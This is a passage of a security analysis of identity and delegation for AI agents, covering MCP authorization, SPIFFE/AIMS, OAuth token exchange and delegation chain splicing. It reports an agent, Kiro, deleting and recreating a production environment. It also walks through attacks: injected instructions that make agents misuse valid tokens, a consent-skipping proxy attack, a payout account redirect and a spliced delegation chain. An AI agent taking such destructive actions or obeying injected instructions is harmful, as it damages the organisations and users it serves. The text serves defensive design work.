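An attacker registers a program with the proxy and gets Alice to follow a link that starts a new authorization. The authorization server recognizes the cookie and the proxy's identifier, so it skips the consent screen. The proxy then gives the attacker's program access in Alice's name. Alice had agreed to let the report agent use the accounting service, but the authorization server recorded only that she had approved the proxy.

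This is close to Hardy's case, since the proxy serves several parties and the accounting service cannot determine which one a request is for. The current MCP specification, released in July 2026, addresses this with fixed rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a proxy with a fixed identifier to obtain the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it contacts the other service. The security guidance requires the proxy to record the clients each user has approved. The proxy's consent page must name the client, list the access requested and show where the tokens will go. If that destination doesn't exactly match the one the client registered, the proxy must reject the request.

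Token forwarding is a related failure. A poorly designed MCP server might accept whatever token the report agent sends and pass it on to the accounting service. The accounting service may rely on the MCP server to have checked the token, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server to extract data. The specification therefore requires a client to name the intended service when it requests a token, and an MCP server to reject any token not issued for that server. The server must never forward the client's token. To call the accounting service, it must obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server.

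Ordinary software can enforce these rules because they are precise, but not every server has to follow them. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login services, notes that authorization is optional in MCP and that the July revision deprecates the kind of self-registration the consent attack relies on. Servers that still support such self-registration need the separate consent. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. A server that follows every token rule can still carry out an injected instruction that arrives with a valid token.

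### What capabilities leave unsolved

Capabilities would prevent several of these failures. The employee asking about salaries has no reference to the salary database, so they cannot pass one to the agent. On ServiceNow, the attacker could only write down the number of the confidential ticket. If the first agent had passed the second agent only a reference to the ticket being categorized, the second agent could not have opened the confidential ticket by its number.

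Hardy's solution relies on a programmer deciding in advance that the compiler will use one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. But in an agent, a model decides at each step which capability to use and what for, and text in an invoice can influence the decision. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the attack as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." An attacker can therefore still combine a capability to read the ledger with one to send mail, just as they could combine a token's permissions.

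Mellafe Zuvic found this gap in the public code of widely used software packages: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents, which can move money. All of them let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call, such as the account that will receive a payment, against a fixed policy before the call runs. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. A separate check on the account number blocked the same call.

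Mellafe Zuvic calls the limit on tools "capability gating", but a tool that can pay any account is much broader than a capability in Hardy's sense. A capability that named the one account allowed to receive the money would stop the attack without any further check. His result is therefore stronger evidence against broad grants than against capabilities themselves.

Defenders of capabilities can reply that narrow grants limit the damage even when an attacker controls the model. *Delegation Without Trust* likewise identifies overly broad delegation as the reason a compromised subagent can cause harm beyond its task. If the report agent receives one capability to read this quarter's ledger and another to send one message to the chief financial officer at a fixed address, an injected instruction cannot change the recipient, open the HR files or approve a payment. Developers are now building tokens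 for agents on this principle.

The reply is convincing when someone can specify the task precisely in advance. It is weaker when the agent has to discover what it needs. For example, if Alice asks it to resolve a disputed invoice with whichever supplier is responsible, she would have to approve each new recipient or give the agent a broader capability from the start.

Dividing the permissions among several agents doesn't necessarily help either. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes two Android apps, one that could read a user's Gmail credentials and another that had internet access, so together they could send the credentials out. A subagent that can only read the ledger and a parent that can only send mail can send out the ledger's contents in the same way, because the subagent returns its findings to the parent as text.

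Even the narrowest grant leaves the content of the report open to manipulation. If a forged record misleads the checking subagent, as in Wang and Mannby's experiment, the agent can give the chief financial officer a false figure in the one message it is allowed to send.

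## Giving an agent its own identity

Under the intersection rule, a service has to look up the agent's own permissions, so it must know which agent is calling. The report agent in the example has its own account, but many real agents instead use a credential created for a person or a group of programs.

### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | What the file store's log shows | When the agent changes role |
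|---|---|---|
| Alice's login | Alice | It keeps all of Alice's permissions |
| Shared service account | The account, which several programs use | It keeps the account's permissions, which have to cover all those programs |
| Static API key | The key, or the account that created it | It keeps the key's permissions until someone replaces the key |
| Short-lived workload identity | This agent | It keeps its permissions unless the new role has its own identity |

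A service account is an account for software. If the report agent shares one with the nightly invoice job, which needs the vendor database, the agent can access that database too. The database's log then can't show which of the two read a record.

A static API key has the same problem and is also easier to steal. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an antipattern for agents, because a key works for anyone who has a copy, doesn't identify its holder, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. A workload identity makes the log more accurate because it belongs to one piece of deployed software. That software receives a credential when it starts and renews it automatically.

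Static keys seem to be common. A 2025 Astrix Security study of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, cited by the blog IAMDevBox, found that 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix sells products for managing non-human identities, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The study counted published code, so a server that nobody runs had the same weight as one with thousands of users. It is reasonable evidence of what developers were writing in 2025, but weak evidence of how companies' agents log in now.

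An outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 involved an agent using a person's permissions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Its sources said that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions.

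Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual change could have had the same effect. It said Kiro asks for authorization by default, the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the outage affected one service in one region. Amazon later began requiring peer review for access to production systems.

The two accounts disagree about whether to blame the AI, but in both, Kiro could delete the environment because the engineer had permission to. A separate identity would have prevented this only if Amazon had also given that identity fewer permissions than the engineer had.

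### SPIFFE identifiers

Several designs for agents reuse the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which companies already use to name ordinary services. A SPIFFE identifier is a string such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/report-agent`. The trust domain, `company.example`, is the organisation or department that runs the issuing system. The rest names one workload in that domain. SPIFFE defines a workload as a piece of software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, and many copies of it may run at once.

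Anyone can type the identifier, so the agent also needs a signed document that contains it. The document can be an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use. The certificate comes with a private key, and the agent proves it holds the key when it connects. The document can also be a signed token, but an attacker who intercepts the token can reuse it, so SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible.

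The agent gets its document from a local interface without a password or other secret. The issuing system identifies the process making the request, so developers don't need to store a secret alongside the program. The keys are short-lived, and the system replaces them often.

SPIFFE assumes that one workload can't steal another's credentials, and whoever runs the system must provide the isolation that prevents it. This assumption often fails for an agent with several roles. If the report agent's planner and sender are two prompts in the same process, separate SPIFFE identifiers don't protect one from the other, because the process can obtain both identity documents.

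### The Agent Identity Management System

Kasselman and colleagues combine SPIFFE with OAuth in a model they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It treats an agent as a workload and introduces no new protocol. For the report agent, it would work as follows:

1. The company assigns the agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that workload identity exists.
2. When the agent starts, a provisioning system checks the software and its environment. It might check that nobody has altered the program, which machine it is running on, or evidence from secure hardware. Each company chooses its own checks, and one may be enough where the risk is low.
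3. If the checks succeed, the system issues a credential that binds the identifier to a cryptographic key and has an expiry time.
4. The agent uses this credential to identify itself to the authorization server, which issues access tokens for the file store and the mail server.
5. The system issues a new credential before the old one expires, and can repeat the checks each time.

The checks can detect a modified program or an unexpected machine, but they probably won't detect prompt injection, because reading a malicious invoice changes neither the agent's program nor the machine it runs on.

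AIMS also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials. The model generates a request to open the ledger, and the surrounding program attaches the credential and sends the request. An injected instruction then can't make the model write the credential into an email, although it can still make the agent misuse it. This rule is harder to follow if the agent can run commands, because the model can obtain a credential with one command if it is stored in a file or setting that those commands can read.

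The agent's proof of identity also has to reach the file store. An agent can prove that it holds its key when it opens an encrypted connection, but a proxy or load balancer often ends that connection and opens a new one. The file store may then be able to identify only the proxy. AIMS therefore includes methods for signing individual requests, so that the file store can verify the agent even through a proxy.

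The last version of the individual draft appeared in July 2026, and by September 9 the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change considerably.

Reviewers had already asked for changes. According to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) in June, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said that it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted the draft to explain how the workload-identity part and OAuth fit together, and whether each could work alone. In July, according to the IETF minutes, one participant opposed the draft because it conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret is one.

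Her objection is serious for agents that run outside a company's servers. If Alice runs an agent on her laptop with a key she pasted in, there may be no provisioning system to check its environment. The draft's authors suggested in June that device-management software could do this check on users' machines, which would help on company laptops but not on most private ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and closed comments in April, according to *What Is IETF AIMS?*, a page by SecureW2, which sells identity products. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, but it sets no requirements. NIST also has a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative.

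### What should have an identity

AIMS requires one identifier per agent but doesn't define what counts as one agent. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), which describes the identifier format AIMS uses, lets each issuer decide. It gives examples of identifiers for an application role, one running instance of that role, and a specific version of its code.

The simplest option would be one identity for the whole product, shared by every copy of the report agent in the company. But that identity would need all the permissions used by copies in different departments. Giving each running copy its own identity can help an investigator find the copy that made a request, but running copies of the same deployed agent all need the same permissions. Microsoft advises against this in Entra Agent ID because the extra identities add work without improving access control or accountability.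 Its advice elsewhere to create a unique identity for each agent instance therefore seems to mean each separately deployed agent, not each running copy.

Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each role when agents in one workflow have different duties. Its example is a retail system with three agents, which handle store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. One team builds all three and they run in the same environment, but each has permissions only for its own resources. In Alice's case, the report agent and the checking subagent would have separate identities, and the checker's would have no permission to send mail. The company could also use separate agents, each with its own identity, to collect the figures and to mail the report. A change of role would then require a different credential, and the log would record the change.

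An identity can also last for only one task. In one of Microsoft's patterns, the agent that coordinates the work creates a temporary identity for one interaction and deletes it when the session ends. This limits any damage to the duration of the task, but creating the identity takes an unpredictable amount of time. Microsoft also says a separate identity for every meeting or document is impractical at high volume, and suggests a shared agent identity with a session number instead.

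Giving each role its own identity looks like the best compromise for the report agent. The company can set each role's permissions once, and an access token can carry the limits for a particular task, so each task doesn't need its own identity.

An identifier tied to a version of the code covers only part of an agent, though it seems attractive for security. A developer can replace the model or rewrite the system prompt without changing the code. The agent's behaviour then changes while the identifier stays the same, unless it also covers the model version and the prompt.

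More detailed identifiers also make a new mistake possible. A service might treat every identifier that begins with `spiffe://company.example/finance/report-agent` as the same agent, and so give the checking subagent the report agent's permissions. Rosomakho and Salowey require services to compare the complete identifier and advise against matching only the beginning unless a policy explicitly allows it.

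Subagents often have no identity of their own. According to the minutes of the July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli described subagents that use their orchestrator's credentials. Another participant asked how they could share a credential that requires its user to prove possession of a key. One way is to run the subagent inside the orchestrator's process, where both can use the same key. The orchestrator's program can also sign any request the subagent gives it.

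### What Microsoft and Google provide

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, now generally available, gives an agent an identity that has its own permissions but not its own credentials. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for all agents of one kind. An administrator can disable all of those agents together. Each agent identity can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it.

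Anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials can obtain tokens for every agent identity that belongs to it. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints when agents run on different platforms or when different teams operate them. Separate identities for the report agent and the checker under one blueprint would stop the checker from sending mail by mistake, but wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over their shared environment.

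Microsoft's logs also don't show by default that a request came from an AI agent. They record a request from an agent identity as an application's. Some agents have an additional user account for systems that accept only users, and the logs record requests made through that account as a user's. An administrator has to look up the identifier separately to find out that an agent made the request.

Google Cloud gives each deployed agent a SPIFFE identifier and an X.509 certificate valid for 24 hours. The agent's access tokens for Google's services work only with that certificate, so someone who steals only a token can't use it. By default, workloads can't share an agent identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it.

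The identifier comes from the resource that hosts the agent. If the company deletes the report agent and deploys a replacement with the same name, code and configuration, the replacement gets a new identifier and none of the old permissions. This is safer than letting any program with the right name inherit access. However, the identifier doesn't change when a deployed agent changes function, so the planner and the sender would share an identity unless the company deployed them separately.

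Google's earlier arrangement relied on a service account that the company created for each project and product. VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path to sensitive Google* reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, extracted the account's credentials from a deployed agent. The researchers found that the account's default permissions let them read files in the customer's project. Google updated its documentation and encouraged customers to use agent identities or manage their service accounts more explicitly. The account's excessive permissions caused the exposure, and an agent identity with the same permissions could have read the same files.

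Services outside Google may not be able to identify the agent. If the report agent uses an online accounting service that accepts only API keys, Google's credential manager can store the key and supply it to the agent. Google can then record which agent requested the key, but the accounting service can identify only the key. Users' credentials are protected more strictly when a company uses the agent identity together with Google's Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise products. In that setup, a gateway decrypts the credentials, so the agent never has access to them.

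### Platforms with many agents

Some platforms host a separate agent for every chat channel, code repository or project. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains why these agents often end up with one shared credential. The person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials at the outside services it will use. Asking an administrator each time is too slow, so the company sets up one credential and all its agents use it. The outside service then can't tell which agent did what.

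Directories can add their own limits. In Entra Agent ID, a third-party platform can create at most 250 agent identities per blueprint when it works without a signed-in user.

Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that the platform should vouch for its agents. If the report agent ran on such a platform and needed the online accounting service, the process would be:

1. An administrator tells the accounting service's authorization server, once, to trust the identities that the platform issues for Alice's company. The administrator also decides which properties of an agent give which permissions, for example that an agent with the role "reporter" may read invoices.
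2. Alice creates the report agent on the platform. Nobody has to register it with the accounting service.
3. The platform signs a short statement with the agent's permanent identifier and properties such as its name, group and role. The statement in Carleton's example is valid for five minutes.
4. The authorization server checks the signature and issues an access token, even though it has never encountered this agent before. The agent's properties determine what it may do.

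The identifier never changes, even if someone renames the agent, and the platform never gives it to another agent. An agent that changed roles could therefore keep its identifier and present a new statement with the new role. The accounting service would recognize the same agent in both roles and could give it different permissions in each. Carleton doesn't describe a role change mid-task. An access token for the old role would still work until it expired.

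The main drawback is that the accounting service has to trust the platform. If an attacker obtained the platform's signing key for Alice's company, they could invent an agent with any role. The service's security also depends on the platform's rules about who can create agents and assign them roles. If a junior colleague could create an agent on the platform and give it the role "reporter", the accounting service would let that agent read invoices, even though the service's administrator had never approved either the agent or the colleague.

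The agents in this design also have no keys of their own, unlike those in AIMS, so anyone who copies a signed statement can use it until it expires. Carleton lists this as an unsolved problem. The draft is an early proposal with many unfinished sections, and it doesn't represent Anthropic's position. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so the platform's statement identifies the report agent but doesn't mention Alice.

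## Tokens that say who is acting for whom

The file store can recognize the report agent by its identity, but it must also check whether the agent is working for Alice, for a colleague or for itself. A delegation token names both the agent and the user it is working for. In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues made an early case for such tokens in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on it, with a credential for the agent and a delegation token that links the agent to its user. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, argued for the same change in October 2025. Its paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends that agents stop impersonating users and act under their own identities with delegated authority.

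The standard way to issue a delegation token, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), is older than either paper. The IETF published it in 2020, and most newer designs for agents build on it.

### Exchanging one token for another

In a token exchange, a program presents a token it already has to an authorization server and receives a different one. Suppose the report agent has an access token for Alice's finance files and wants the checking subagent to read them too. Under the rules that Jones and colleagues set out, the exchange would work as follows:

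1. The report agent authenticates to the authorization server with its own credentials. Each deployment decides whether to require this step, but without it anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.
2. The agent sends a subject token, which represents the party for whom it is making the request. Here this is the access token that names Alice.
3. It also sends an actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token. The checking subagent got this token earlier by logging in under its own identity.
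4. The agent specifies the service where the checker will use the new token, and the scope. It asks for permission to read finance files at the file store.
5. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. It can refuse the request, for example because it covers too many services, or grant a different scope from the one requested. If the scope differs, the server has to state it in the response.
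6. The server returns the new token, usually with its lifetime. It normally doesn't include a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens.

The actor token is optional. If the report agent leaves it out, the exchange can only produce impersonation, with a token that names Alice alone. Including it doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server decides whether to put both names in the new token.

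These tokens are often JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of named values called claims. Before the exchange, the report agent's token might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "exp": 1796486400,
  "scope": "finance.read",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "checking-subagent" }
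}
```

The first four claims give the issuer, the audience, the expiry time and the scope. The `sub` claim names the subject, Alice, whose authority the token represents. The `act` claim names the current actor, and `may_act` names a party that is allowed to become the actor. After the exchange, the checker's token would contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
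  "exp": 1796486400,
  "scope": "finance.read",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. The checker is therefore acting for Alice now, and the report agent did so before it. The new token has no `may_act` claim, but this doesn't stop the checker from passing Alice's authority on again, because the standard doesn't require the claim or its enforcement.

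When a single agent acts for Alice, an ordinary OAuth token can name them both. Alice is in `sub`, and the report agent is in `client_id`, the claim for the program that requested the token. The `act` claim is more useful once an agent passes its work to another agent.

The report agent keeps its own token, because an exchange normally doesn't affect the tokens used in it. It also receives the checker's token from the server and has to pass it to the checker. Unless that token works only with the checker's key, the report agent could use it too, and the file store would log the request as the checker's.

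### Which names count

Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it applies its access policy. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The file store can therefore base its decision on what the checker may do for Alice, but it must ignore the report agent.

This differs from the 1993 calculus, in which "Checker for Agent for Alice" is a principal of its own and an access list can have an entry for it. Under RFC 8693, the file store has to make the same access decision whether Alice started the checker herself or another agent did. The rule simplifies decisions for services, which may have no information about the earlier agents, but it leaves more for the authorization server to get right.

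Suppose the company lets the checker's account write to the finance files because another team uses it to correct errors. Alice can write to them too, but the report agent's account can only read them. If the token's scope covered writing, the file store would allow a change because both Alice and the checker have permission. The report agent could then edit the ledger by starting a subagent.

The authorization server can prevent this by refusing to issue a scope that exceeds what the report agent could do. Jones and colleagues leave this policy to each deployment. The chain in the token doesn't help the file store detect the problem, because `act` records only who each actor was and not the limits on each delegation, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*. Other kinds of token can enforce those limits at every step.

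The `act` claim also doesn't show a change of function unless each role has its own identity.

### Other on-behalf-of flows

Microsoft has its own flow called "on-behalf-of", which uses different parameters from RFC 8693. A service that has received a user's access token sends it to Microsoft's authorization server, along with its own credentials, and gets a token for the next service. The first token must have the requesting service as its audience, so a program can't exchange a token meant for another. The new token identifies the user and the program that requested it, but it has no nested list of earlier callers. If the checker got its token this way, the token would identify Alice and the checker to the file store but not the report agent, which an investigator would have to find in other logs.

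Neither flow includes a step for Alice to approve this particular agent acting for her. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposes adding that step at the start of the process. A new parameter, `requested_actor`, identifies the agent in the request that brings Alice to the consent page. Another, `actor_token`, authenticates the agent when the client exchanges the temporary code for an access token. The process can begin when a service rejects the agent's request, so that Alice gives consent when the agent needs access. The access token then records the delegation from her to the agent through the client.

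This is useful when one chat application gives Alice access to many agents. In ordinary OAuth the application is the client, so she may consent to the application without choosing an agent. If her consent names the report agent, it wouldn't cover an HR agent in the same application. However, the draft was an individual proposal, last revised in August 2025, and it expired on 26 February 2026.

### Crossing company boundaries

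If the report agent needs invoices from an online accounting service, a token from Alice's company is usually no use there. The accounting service has its own authorization server and so belongs to a different trust domain. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with an older OAuth standard to get across:

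1. The report agent finds the address of the accounting service's authorization server.
2. It presents Alice's token to her company's authorization server and names the accounting service's authorization server as the audience.
3. The company's server returns a signed authorization grant. The grant isn't an access token and can't open any files. In the draft's example it lasts 60 seconds.
4. The agent presents the grant to the accounting service's authorization server.
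5. That server checks the signature against the company's public key and works out which of its users Alice is. If it can't identify her, it must refuse. Otherwise it issues an access token of its own.
6. The agent uses this token to request the invoices.

The two companies must already have agreed to trust each other's servers, usually by exchanging keys. The draft also recommends that a grant name only one authorization server as its audience. Otherwise the accounting service could use the grant to get access at a third company.

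Either server may change the claims as they pass from one to the other. If Alice has a different user name at the accounting service, one of the servers has to translate it. Her company can also remove details the other side doesn't need. In one of the draft's examples, a bank tells a payment gateway the customer's transaction limit but not the type of account. Unlike RFC 8693, the draft tells authorization servers to verify that a requested scope gives no more privilege than the subject token had.

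The report agent's name can get lost in this process. The draft is meant to preserve the user's identity and what she authorized, but it makes information about other services in the chain optional and doesn't define how to represent the claims that pass between the companies. Unless the two companies agree to keep the `act` claim, the accounting service may receive a token that shows the request is for Alice but not that an agent made it.

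With identity chaining, the accounting service can prove that Alice's company vouched for the request, but it has to rely on the company's account of what happened before that. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) therefore goes somewhat too far in presenting identity chaining as a way for companies to prove that someone with the right to do so authorized every step.

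A related design, informally called Cross-App Access, uses trust that many companies have already set up. Employees often log in to outside services through single sign-on, in which the employer's identity provider confirms who they are. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) lets an application use this confirmation to get access to another company's service. The application gives the identity provider proof of Alice's login and receives a grant for the accounting service's authorization server, which already trusts that provider. It then exchanges the grant for an access token.

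Because the request goes through the employer's identity provider, the employer can refuse it even if Alice would agree. The identity provider is therefore one place to enforce O, the set of actions the employer allows agents to take. The design suits work started by a logged-in user. No one logs in to start the nightly invoice job, so it would need another way to identify itself, such as Carleton's proposal for platforms that vouch for their agents.

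### Tying a call to one transaction

When the report agent requests the ledger, the file store may have to call several internal services, such as an index that finds the file and a storage service that reads it. If the file store passed Alice's access token to each of them, a compromised index could use it to read every other finance file the token covers.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) replaces the access token with a narrower one that is signed, short-lived and used inside a single trust domain. According to DeCock, the new token records who started the transaction, for what purpose and with what parameters. The storage service could then verify that the transaction is a request to read this quarter's ledger, and refuse if the index requests a different file.

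This protects a request after it reaches the file store but, as with any other valid token, doesn't show whether Alice wanted the request.

The basic design identifies users and software but has no dedicated field for agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that started it. An agent working independently may omit the principal. If the nightly invoice job did this, internal services would have no record of who is responsible for the work, although the company could instead list the system that started the job as the principal.

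An internal transaction can also lead to a call to another company. A transaction token shouldn't leave its trust domain, because it may reveal how the company's systems work. DeCock describes a draft from the summer of 2026 that combines the two designs. In that draft, the company's authorization server takes the transaction token as the subject token, removes the internal details and issues a grant that the other company can accept.

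These specifications are at very different stages:

| Specification | Named source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Jones and colleagues | Published standard |
| Identity chaining | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved for publication as a standard; version 17 was in the RFC Editor's queue in August 2026 |
| Identity assertion grant | Parecki and colleagues | Working-group draft; version 04, from May 2026, was due to expire on 22 November without a new revision |
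| Transaction tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group draft with consensus on the text; the group planned to submit it for approval in December 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Raut | Individual draft; version 02, from May 2026 |
| On-behalf-of authorization for a named agent | Dissanayaka and Senarath | Individual draft; expired in February 2026 |

### Splicing two chains

A signature on a token proves which authorization server issued it, but the request for the token may have been misleading. In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya wrote to the IETF's OAuth mailing list about a way to make an uncompromised server sign a false delegation chain. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, the attached paper, notes that the server validates the subject token and the actor token separately. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that they belong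 together.

Suppose there are two legitimate chains in Alice's company. Alice has delegated to the report agent, which delegates to the checker. Bob, an accountant, has delegated to an invoice agent, which delegates to a bookkeeping agent that can write to the ledger. The attack would work as follows:

1. An attacker takes over the report agent, which has a valid token for Alice.
2. The attacker gets a valid credential for the bookkeeping agent. It may have leaked into a shared log, or the attacker may control the bookkeeping agent too and have it log in normally.
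3. The report agent requests an exchange, with Alice's token as the subject token and the bookkeeping agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The authorization server finds both tokens valid. It issues a token with Alice as the subject, the bookkeeping agent as the current actor and the report agent as the previous one.

The file store now receives a correctly signed token for a delegation nobody approved, from Alice through the report agent to the bookkeeping agent. If the scope covers finance files in general and the file store applies the intersection rule, the attacker can use the spliced token to change the figures in the ledger. The report agent can only read the ledger for Alice, because its own account can't write, but the bookkeeping agent and Alice can both write. A read-only scope would prevent the change.

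The paper lists five conditions for the attack:

- The system uses nested `act` claims to record chains with several agents.
- The attacker controls an agent that takes part in more than one chain.
- This agent can present a subject token from one chain together with an actor credential from somewhere else.
- The authorization server doesn't check whether the two belong to the same delegation.
- Some service uses the recorded chain for more than plain logging, for example to attribute actions in an audit or to decide how far to trust a request.

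The second condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the example, the report agent never takes part in Bob's chain, and according to the paper, one legitimate chain and a second agent's credential are enough.

An obvious objection to the fifth condition is that RFC 8693 already forbids services to base access decisions on earlier actors, so a service that does so has a bug of its own. The paper replies that organisations will rely on the chain anyway. Auditors will use it to find out who authorized an action, and policy software will use it to count the delegations or check that a human was involved. This reply is convincing for audits, where a false chain could put the blame on the wrong agent, but less so for access decisions, because the standard can't protect a service that ignores an explicit rule.

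When making access decisions, however, services that follow RFC 8693 consider the current actor, and that actor is wrong in the spliced token too. The file store in the example followed the rule and still let the attacker change the ledger. The fifth condition is therefore unnecessary wherever permissions depend on which agent is acting.

The claim that a spliced chain "never happened" is also debatable. The record is false if the attacker stole the bookkeeping agent's credential, because that agent took no part. But if the attacker controls both agents, the record is accurate: the report agent passed Alice's authority to the bookkeeping agent, though without permission. An authorization server therefore needs to check whether one agent may pass Alice's authority to the other, as well as whether the two tokens come from the same process.

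The `may_act` claim can be part of the answer. If the claim in Alice's token names only the checker, a server that enforces it will reject the bookkeeping agent. But the claim is optional, and it restricts only the actor's identity, so an attacker who has stolen the checker's credential or controls the checker would still pass.

Someone also has to know in advance which agents to list. Ayesha Dissanayaka, co-author of the expired draft on consent for a named agent, agreed in reply that the standard had a gap but saw listing agents in advance as a practical problem. Agents often find out which subagents they need only while working, so a complete list could make tokens very large and would require the user to foresee the whole task.

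Dissanayaka suggested that the agent return to the authorization server whenever it needs another subagent. The server would check its policy, or ask Alice if the risk was high, and issue a token addressed to that subagent. In the later exchange, the audience of the subject token would have to match the identity in the actor token, so a token addressed to the checker could not be exchanged using the bookkeeping agent's credential. Microsoft's flow similarly lets a service exchange only tokens addressed to itself.

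Chhaya supported the idea but pointed out that a compromised report agent could request a token addressed to the bookkeeping agent. The audience check therefore works only if the authorization server also decides whether that delegation is allowed. The check can also fail in ordinary use, for example if the token is addressed to a service while the actor token identifies one of its running copies. Every delegation would need another call to the server, and agents couldn't delegate while it was down.

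In March, Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that the security guidance needed more detail but doubted that the standard needed more mandatory requirements. He argued that an authorization server can't know in advance which agents a model will choose, so each server has to decide whether to accept an exchange based on the risk. He wanted any standard for chains of actors to go into a separate draft. He also noted that a full chain reveals past interactions, which not every organisation will want to disclose.

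Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) accepted the separate draft and narrowed the request, asking mainly that the specifications name the attacks so that developers would consider them. Chhaya wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of a delegation chain, and said this was because nobody had told the developers to look. These were individuals' views, not a decision by the working group.

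Chhaya's request seems reasonable, because developers can't weigh a risk they don't know about. But the evidence for the attack is an argument from the standard's text, developed with help from Claude and Gemini. The paper's three scenarios, set in a hospital, a shared software platform and a deployment system, are hypothetical, and it reports no test against a real authorization server. It establishes that a server can follow RFC 8693 and still issue a spliced token, but how many servers would do so depends on their policies.

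Several individual drafts from 2026 address parts of the problem. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026) would make the use of `act` consistent across different kinds of token, but it leaves each deployment to decide who may act for whom, and that decision is what would stop a splice. *OAUTH-ACTOR-CHAIN* (Prasad, 2026) addresses the lack of common rules for validating a chain across several exchanges. Other drafts would require a signature for each step so that an investigator could verify the history later.

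### The Entra actor-token flaw

The paper also cites CVE-2025-55241, a vulnerability in Microsoft's identity service Entra ID. Microsoft's own services used "actor tokens" to act for users, and the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an attacker could use these tokens to impersonate an administrator in another organisation. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2025.

In reply, Lombardo attributes it to two failures. The actor token was inside an unsigned token, so the attacker could change the user named in the outer token. The Azure AD Graph API also didn't check that the actor token came from the organisation whose data the attacker wanted. An attacker could therefore get a genuine actor token in their own organisation, wrap it in a token that named an administrator at Alice's company, and send it to the API.

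Lombardo argued that a signature check would have prevented the attack, so the attack had little to do with splicing. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than the paper had suggested. The second failure does resemble splicing, since the API accepted a genuine credential in a context where it didn't belong. But the same fixes wouldn't stop splicing, because a spliced token has a valid signature from the right authorization server, and a check on the organisation would pass when both chains belong to the same company, as Alice's and Bob's do.

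## When one agent changes role within a task

When an agent passes work to another agent through a token exchange, the authorization server can check the handover. But a single agent can switch from collecting figures to mailing them without contacting any server. The program and model stay the same, and the only visible difference may be a new line in the agent's instructions.

### What changes and what stays

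Suppose the company divides the report agent's work between a collector, which may read finance files but can't send mail, and a sender, which may send one message to the chief financial officer but can't read files. When the agent switches from collector to sender, the program has to replace the credential, the list of tools the model can call and the approvals in force. If Alice told the collector that it needn't ask before each action, she agreed only to reads, so the sender shouldn't treat this as permission to send mail without asking.

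Unless a developer removes them, several other things stay:

| What stays | What the new role gains |
|---|---|
| Old credential | The collector's token works until it expires, so the sender can still read finance files. |
| Open session | If the file store checks permissions only when a connection opens, the sender can keep reading through the collector's connection. |
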